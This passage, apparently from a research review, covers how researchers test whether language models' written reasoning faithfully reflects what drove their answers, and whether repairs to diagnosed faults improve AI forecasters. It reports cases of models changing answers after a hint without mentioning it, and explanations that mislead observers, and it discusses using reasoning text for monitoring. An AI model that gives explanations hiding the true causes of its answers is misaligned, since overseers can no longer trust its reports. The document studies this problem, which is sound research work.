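Deleting an article from a prompt shows how far that article moved the forecast. Researchers often use such experiments to score how faithful a piece of reasoning is. To check such a score, they need some texts known to be faithful and others known to be unfaithful. Nobody has these for ordinary questions, because nobody knows what the model's real reasoning was. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore treats all existing scores as proxies. To check the scores, researchers have to construct cases with a known answer or ask experts to label real ones.

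### Giving a model a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give models false beliefs. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one version of a model the belief that she is a researcher and another the belief that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer No, but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first and unfaithful to the second.

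A good test should score the faithful explanation higher. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

diagnosticity = pairs with the faithful explanation scored higher / all pairs.

Random scores would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on four tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the results for the tests that apply to step-by-step reasoning:

| Test | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Range over all tasks and both models |
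|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.286–0.752 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.266–0.824 |
| Add mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.405–0.599 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.509–0.609 |
| Compare which input words matter for the answer and for the reasoning (CC-SHAP) | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318–0.939 |

No test beat chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring significantly above chance in five of eight measurements, but its score never exceeded 0.609. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well on fact-checking with Qwen but gave results in the wrong direction with Gemma. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

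Two other tests scored close to zero, mostly because the study counts ties as failures. These tests give yes-or-no verdicts, so both explanations in a pair often get the same one. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots test to a yes-or-no verdict, its fact-checking score with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Anyone scoring forecast rationales should therefore record how far the probability moves, not just whether it crosses 0.5.

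The researchers also can't be sure that the "known" reasons are the real ones. In the main experiments, they put the false fact in the prompt and supplied ready-made explanations, but a false fact may not affect a model's answer if it contradicts what the model learned in training. They checked whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. On the analogy task, this was true for fewer than half the pairs. The best score in the study, CC-SHAP's 0.939, comes from that task, so it may not show that CC-SHAP succeeded.

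### Expert labels and wrong answers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead has experts label real reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) uses the benchmark's roughly 1,300 labelled traces from four models to analyse right and wrong answers separately. The wrong answers more closely resemble failed forecasts.

The experts judged 45% of the traces with wrong answers to be unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. As a result, predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer is wrong gives an AUROC of 0.696, and none of the automatic scores did better.

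One standard score removes each step of the reasoning in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = average over steps of |*P*(answer, all steps) − *P*(answer, one step removed)|.

A higher score means the answer depends more on what the model wrote, which is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning. Against the expert labels, the score's AUROC was 0.349, so it ranked an unfaithful trace above a faithful one about two times in three. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer hardly changes. They also cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which related scores also did worse than chance on tasks built so that the true reasoning was known.

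| AUROC against expert labels | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the trace | 0.830 | 0.679 |

None of the automatic scores did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, although the samples were too small to rule out modest effects. GPT-4o-mini, which read each trace without knowing the correct answer, could still somewhat tell the two kinds of trace apart. It scored 0.679 overall, partly because of differences between the four models, and between 0.60 and 0.66 within each model.

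Reading may have outperformed experiments here partly because the labels also came from readers. If people and GPT-4o-mini find the same passages suspicious, they will agree whether or not those passages are unfaithful. The experts could probably also see which answers were wrong, which may have affected their labels.

There is direct evidence that people are bad at identifying which step in a reasoning text influenced a later one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with questions whose answers they established by experimenting on the text. Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% by chance.

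To avoid relying on human labels, Angdembay and colleagues also collected cases where a model first answered wrongly, then answered correctly after a hint without mentioning it. The step-removal score again ranked more pairs of traces wrongly than rightly, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the models solved 59% of these problems when run once more without the hint, so many of the hint's apparent effects may be sampling noise. The comparison traces also came from problems the models had solved without a hint, where removing a step should matter less.

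Reading activations doesn't settle the question either. Angdembay and colleagues used a probe to separate faithful from unfaithful wrong answers in Llama (AUROC 0.67), but could not detect the difference reliably in Qwen. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) studied small models explaining code and found that their activations matched an automatic checker's output 98.6% of the time, while their written explanations described unrelated algorithms.

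### Scoring a forecast rationale

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a central bank's committee is split, and forecasts a 0.70 probability of a rate rise. A researcher deletes that sentence from the reasoning, and the forecast stays at 0.70. The model may never have used the split, or it may have read about it again in the news article, which is still in the prompt. Deleting the fact from both places would help distinguish these explanations, but a researcher who scored the sentence by editing the reasoning alone would judge it irrelevant in either case.

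The experiments with inserted errors showed that a large change does not prove faithfulness either. The weak results for these scores are less of a problem for article-removal experiments, which measure how an input affects the forecast.

Different tests can give different results for the same reasoning. In their paper on hints, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and applied two other tests, one that replaces the reasoning with dots and one that makes the model "unlearn" individual steps. For one small Llama model, at least half of the texts that could be checked by unlearning passed. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training a model to do better on one test did not always improve its results on others. A claim that 40% of a forecaster's rationales are faithful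 therefore means little without the name of the test. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, the test should also allow for answers and explanations that vary between runs.

Rationales are harder to test for forecasts than for arithmetic problems, where the researcher knows which intermediate steps lead to the answer. A forecaster can arrive at a probability of 0.70 from past cases, a poll or a mixture of both, and all of these may be reasonable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that "ground truth" for faithfulness is tied to the tasks researchers build to obtain it, and none of the tasks above is a forecast.

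Zaman and Srivastava's method could be adapted to forecast rationales. One prompt might include an invented article in which the bank's governor rules out a rise, and another an invented article reporting a collapse in inflation. If both forecasts are 0.10, a rationale that cites the governor can be faithful only to the first. The researcher would first have to delete each article and confirm that the forecast changes. Even then, the labels would cover only forecasts that depend on one decisive article, while many real forecasts combine a lot of weak evidence.

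### Predicting the answer to an altered question

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to know a model's true reasoning by starting from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The paper also argues that hint tests are becoming less useful because hints change newer models' answers less often.

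In one of their tasks, a model reads a short profile of an employee and says whether that person is likely to leave the company soon. An observer sees the profile and the answer, then predicts the model's answer for another employee who differs in one or two respects, such as working overtime. The observer makes this prediction once without the model's explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the improvement in accuracy:

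gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

An observer who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers also divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without explanations. If an observer predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is 6 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%.

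Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five other models as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its answers, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% when normalised. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model's answers vary between runs. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

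*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help both people and model observers, but how much they help depends on how the researchers alter the questions.

A helpful explanation needn't come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
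|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, but the outsider's provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this test for people, and models pass it by a small margin. Most of what an observer learns from the model's explanation might also have come from a sensible reader of the same profile, so an analyst who finds a rationale informative may be learning mainly about the question.

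Some explanations mislead readers. Between 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

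Three of the seven tasks are close to forecasting, since they involve predicting whether an employee will leave, a cancer will recur or a bank's marketing will succeed. But the answers are yes or no, and each input is a short list of features instead of a set of news articles. To test rationales for probability forecasts, a researcher could change an article and have observers predict the new forecast. If their average error were 0.12 without the rationale and 0.09 with it, the rationale would have removed a quarter of the error. The control should be another model's rationale for a similar forecast.

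### A model trained to read traces

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) asked how much a single reasoning trace reveals about a model's behaviour. Their "Behavior Forecaster" predicts what another model will do, not events in the world. To build it, they trained a copy of that model on traces labelled with the results of repeated runs.

Its two tasks are to predict how often the model would give the same answer again and how much each part of the prompt mattered. If the model gives an answer in 9 of 10 runs, and in 3 of 10 after the researchers remove a sentence, that sentence scores (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 ≈ 0.67. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks by reading the prompt, trace and answer, without any training. The table gives rank correlations between the predictions and the measured results.

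| Model being predicted, and task | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, same answer again | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B, parts of the prompt | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, same answer again | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, parts of the prompt | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The untrained readers did much worse at predicting whether the answer would recur. They came close at predicting which parts of the prompt mattered for OLMo, the study's main model. An analyst who blames a forecast on a particular article is attempting this second task.

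The OLMo results also vary by type of question. Claude predicted repeat answers slightly better than the trained model did (correlations of 0.607 and 0.580) on claims to check against Wikipedia evidence, probably the closest of the three question types to forecasting from news. The trained model's large overall lead came mainly from artificial logic puzzles, where its correlation was 0.627 and Claude's was 0.069.

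The reasoning may have contributed little to the predictions about the prompt. When the researchers withheld it and trained on only the prompt and the answer, the correlation fell from 0.723 to 0.714. The loss was substantial only for predicting repeat answers, where the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316, although the paper describes it as substantial on both tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude always saw the reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done without it. They may have relied mostly on the question to judge which sentences mattered.

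For repeat answers, the trace contains information that the two readers missed. Even with the trace, their correlations were about 0.31, matching what the trained model achieved without it. Some of the trained model's advantage must come from its training on thousands of labelled examples of OLMo's behaviour. That training transferred poorly to types of question it didn't include, where the model's correlations for repeat answers were between 0.005 and 0.242 until the researchers trained it further.

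A developer could train such a model on a forecaster's own traces, which might be worthwhile for flagging unstable forecasts among thousands. For a single important miss, running the forecaster thirty times would be simpler.

### Where the disagreement lies

Barez and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They still recommend keeping it for communication, and accept that text that omits parts of the computation can give enough insight for a particular task. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports experiments suggesting that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

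Much of this dispute is about the standard for judging a rationale. Suppose a model switches to an answer because a professor recommended it, then writes a sensible argument that doesn't mention the professor. Even if they agreed about what the model did, Barez and colleagues would call the text unfaithful, Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete, and METR could still find it useful if it contained the information a monitor was looking for.

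The papers disagree about some facts. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how much accuracy drops when steps are removed, but the results against expert labels cast doubt on scores of that type. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations become less faithful as models grow. Mayne and colleagues found that larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, with no clear trend among proprietary models. The two findings on size may be compatible, since a larger model could depend less on its written steps and still describe its criteria better.

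Someone analysing a failed forecast needs a narrower standard than either side proposes, which is whether the rationale identifies the cause of the error. A rationale can meet this standard while omitting a dozen influences that each moved the forecast by one percentage point, but not if it omits the rumour that raised the forecast from 0.30 to 0.62, however informative it is otherwise.

METR's argument, which treats the reasoning as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, may also apply less well to forecasts. A model that has to write something down to complete a task will probably reveal part of how it did so, but the forced-answering experiments suggest that some forecasters barely need the scratchpad. An analyst could run a forced-answering test before reading the rationale closely.

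## Whether fixing the diagnosed fault improves forecasts

One way to test a diagnosis is to fix the suspected fault. If the diagnosis is right, the fix should improve scores on new questions, and most of the improvement should come from questions where the fault was present.

Suppose an analyst thinks a merger forecaster errs because its prompts leave out large shareholders who oppose the deal. The developer adds a search of the share register and runs both versions on 400 new deals. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the analyst marks the 100 deals whose original prompts left out such a shareholder. If the average Brier score falls from 0.30 to 0.20 on those 100 and stays at 0.15 on the other 300, that is strong evidence for the diagnosis. If the score instead falls by 0.025 in both groups, the overall gain is the same, but the missing shareholders probably don't explain it.

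The test questions have to be new because a change can improve the scores on a list of failures while making the forecaster worse overall. In the earlier example of 1,000 well-calibrated forecasts of 5%, the 50 worst scores were due to bad luck. Raising every forecast to 15% lowers the average squared error on those 50 from 0.90 to 0.72, but raises the average over all 1,000 from 0.0475 to 0.0575.

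Most studies of repairs report only average scores over all questions, so they don't show whether the gains came from the questions where the fault occurred.

### Repairs to the merger forecaster

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* compares several versions of one system. The paper splits each version's weighted Brier score into calibration error and what this report calls separation error, which is high when the forecasts poorly distinguish risky deals from safe ones.

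| Version | Score | Calibration error | Separation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o with recalibrated probabilities | 0.186 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Fine-tuned system | 0.151 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| Fine-tuned, basic deal facts only | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.137 |
| Fine-tuned without hindsight-guided reports | 0.183 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| Fine-tuned without extra copies of failed deals | 0.170 | 0.058 | 0.112 |

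Recalibration replaces each probability with another, using a rising curve fitted to past outcomes. It leaves the reasoning unchanged, so the improvement in score from 0.201 to 0.186 supports the label "miscalibration" for the base model. Two other standard recalibration methods made the score worse (0.214 and 0.222), which weakens that support. The 17 errors that GPT-5 attributed to miscalibration came from the fine-tuned system, so the base model's result provides little evidence about their cause.

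Restricting the fine-tuned system to basic facts, such as the parties, dates and voting thresholds, worsened its score by 0.021. All of the loss was in separation, as one would expect if the missing material helped the model recognise risky deals. This supports "missing context" as a general cause of error. Adding back only the report on share ownership improved the score to 0.158, which fits the researchers' example of the overlooked blocking shareholder. They write that every report helped when added back alone, but with the report on similar past mergers the score was 0.175, slightly worse than with the basic facts only. Few of these smaller differences are statistically clear.

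However, the 60 "missing context" errors concern facts that the system lacked, and supplying those is different from removing facts that it had. The direct remedy would be to turn on web search, which the researchers had switched off and which they expect would reduce these errors. A fair test would need live deals, so that the system couldn't look up the outcomes. An easier test would be to add the missing fact to each of the 60 prompts, do the same for prompts that also lacked something but led to successful forecasts, and rerun them all.

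The hindsight-guided reports are the closest thing to a remedy for "missed signal", since they train the model to recognize which of the available facts deserved attention. Leaving them out of training worsened the score by 0.032, of which 0.023 was in calibration and only 0.009 in separation. Learning to notice neglected warnings should mainly improve how well the model separates deals.

Fine-tuning as a whole followed the same pattern, improving the score by 0.050 and leaving separation unchanged, although the researchers caution that their measure of separation is coarse. Part of the gain comes from training on extra copies of failed deals, which probably lowers the model's probabilities of success across the board. Lower probabilities help because the score counts good and bad outcomes equally, even though about 86% of the test deals ended well for shareholders. Without the extra copies,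 the score was worse, at 0.170, and the entire loss was in calibration.

### Supplying more information

Sarfati and colleagues found the largest difference in accuracy linked to missing information. Accuracy was 86% to 94% on questions whose retrieved news contained the answer, and 26% to 33% on questions whose news didn't. They concluded that good retrieval is critical to accurate forecasts.

That may be true, but these figures compare different questions, not the same questions before and after a repair. News is more likely to name the answer when an event is already scheduled or has a clear favourite, and those questions would be easier anyway. For example, some article will probably name the court once it has announced a hearing, but a better search can't find the answer if no court has taken the case yet. To test the repair, a researcher would take the questions whose prompts lacked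 the answer, improve the search without moving the cut-off date, and measure accuracy again. I expect the gain would be much smaller than 60 percentage points.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied the information that models received on the same questions. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament, with none, some or all of a summary of comments by forecasters on the site. They measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. With the full summary, log loss fell by 0.038 from 0.567 in one set of runs and by 0.008 from 0.548 in another. Both standard errors were 0.039, so neither change is distinguishable from zero.

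When Schneider and Schramm read the rationales, those written with more information seemed better and often cited facts that looked relevant. Someone who judged the fix only by reading the rationales would have called it a success. The result doesn't refute the diagnosis of "missing context", though, because the study could have missed a useful improvement, and the summaries may not have contained the facts the models needed.

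Changing the search tool may not help much either. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but searched in different ways, and any differences between their scores could have been noise.

A rival diagnosis would call for a different repair. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models' forecasts disagreed with markets mainly because the models confidently misremembered facts, not because they didn't know them. It recommends reducing false memories before expanding what models know. An experiment that supplies the correct facts in the prompt could help distinguish the two problems, because a model that merely lacks a fact should then use it, whereas a model that misremembers it may still rely on its false memory.

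### Telling the model to avoid the fault

The easiest repair is to add an instruction to the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested 37 such instructions against a plain prompt, using four models and 100 questions. Some targeted faults that analysts often name. The table gives the estimated change in Brier score (negative is better) and the forecasts' average distance from 0.5.

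| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | | 0.134 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 0.137 |
| Guard against anchoring | +0.001 | 0.119 |
| Criticise your own forecast | −0.004 | 0.165 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 0.159 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 0.199 |

Of these, only the Bayesian instruction had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis. A simpler analysis favoured the base-rate prompt, but it did not account for the tendency of forecasts on the same question to go wrong together. In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising instructions, added two reasoning models, and again found no reliable improvement.

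A model that followed the warning about overconfidence should have moved its forecasts towards 0.5, but the forecasts stayed where they were. The instruction apparently didn't change the behaviour it was aimed at, so its failure to improve accuracy is no evidence about whether overconfidence caused the errors. The models may also have had little overconfidence to correct, since their forecasts were already close to 0.5.

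The Bayesian result is ambiguous for a similar reason. That prompt produced the boldest forecasts, so overconfidence may have worsened the forecasts, rather than the reasoning method the prompt prescribed.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is a better study because it measures the fault itself before and after the repair. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for a share, without its name or the dates, and asked for the next month's return. They used regression to estimate how much weight the forecast gave to the latest month's return. In the actual data, this weight was −0.048, meaning that a high return in one month tended to be followed by a slightly lower one in the next.

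| Version | Weight on the latest month |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.394 |
| "You are a sophisticated rational investor." | 0.430 |
| Prompt that describes extrapolation bias and says to avoid it | 0.234 |
| Fine-tuned on actual returns | −0.120 |

The diagnosis that the model extrapolates recent trends was correct, but one instruction had no useful effect and the other removed less than half of the weight on those trends. Someone who tried only the first instruction could have wrongly rejected the diagnosis.

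Fixing a fault doesn't guarantee more accurate forecasts. Fine-tuning stopped the model from chasing trends but made its forecasts too optimistic. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%.

More detailed instructions don't necessarily work better. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models on questions about choices under risk. Telling them to act as rational investors helped modestly, but giving them a four-step procedure for reasoning rationally didn't. Giving them the key findings of Kahneman and Tversky's classic paper on the subject reduced rational answers by about 29%.

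### Rewriting prompts after reading the failures

In 2025, Metaculus automated something close to what an analyst does with a list of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 25 prompts, and the system scored them on 112 training questions. Gemini then revised the best five, with access to the reasoning from the questions where they scored worst, and also combined prompts. After trying 100 prompts in total, the system tested the best few on 230 new questions.

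The scores compare each forecast with the Metaculus community's forecast, not with the outcome. A forecast therefore can't score badly just because something improbable happened, but the scoring also penalises a bot for being right when the community is wrong. Always answering 50% earns 0 points, and copying the community would have earned 38.8.

| Model | Original prompt | Best two new prompts |
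|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 | 0.40 and 11.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 21.53 and 19.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 | 16.28 and 18.11 |

The gain was clear for the weakest model, moderate for GPT-4.1 and absent for DeepSeek-R1. The prompts developed for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but did worse than the original prompt on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. If the prompts corrected a fault, either DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't have it or the same wording didn't fix it in them.

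The experiment also can't show that the improvement came from reading the failures. Trying 100 prompts and keeping the best would probably produce an improvement even if Gemini's diagnoses were worthless. A second run in which Gemini revised the prompts without seeing any reasoning would separate the effect of the diagnoses from the effect of selecting the best prompt.

The evidence from bot builders is only suggestive. Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament and correlated 33 features with the scores of about 42 bots. No correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests. Four had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, but one or two would be expected by chance.

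Bots' scores had a correlation of 0.00 with significant manual review of their outputs, 0.02 with explicit base rates and −0.07 with self-critique. But there were only 37 answers about manual review, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. Builders may also review outputs more closely when a bot is doing badly, which would hide any benefit. Web scraping had a correlation of 0.33 with score, and Metaculus advises builders to focus more on research than on reasoning features. This fits the "missing context" diagnosis, but builders who add scraping may differ in other ways, such as how much time they spend on their bots.

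### Gains that come from something else

A repair can succeed even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. *AIA Forecaster* treats hedging as a common fault of language models and corrects it with Platt scaling, which changes every probability by the same rule:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds.

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.78 and one of 0.30 becomes 0.22. This helps whenever forecasts are too close to 0.5, whether the model learned to hedge in training, gives too little weight to strong evidence, or is one of several whose average forecast is too cautious. An improvement shows that the forecasts as a group were too close to 0.5, but it doesn't identify the cause.

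The same correction can also do harm. Platt scaling was one of the two methods that worsened the merger forecasts. In the Metaculus survey, bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 1 tended to score lower, though the correlation (−0.30) was again not significant.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a repair for inconsistent forecasts and included controls that most repair studies lack. Forecasts are inconsistent when, for example, a model gives a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. The researchers trained a small model to read a GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities and reasoning on a group of related questions and revise them together. On new questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3% and the inconsistencies shrank by more than 80%.

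Much of the benefit of looking at related questions may come from having more forecasts to combine, rather than from greater consistency. Averaging ten ordinary runs of the same question improved the score by 6.6% without addressing consistency. Adjusting the probabilities mathematically until no inconsistency remained improved it by only 2.8%, and when an untrained model made them fully consistent, the score got 4.0% worse.

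When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's text from the trained model, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. That text included both the forecaster's reasoning and the evidence it had found, so the trained model may have used the evidence to make better forecasts without learning what had gone wrong in the original forecasts.
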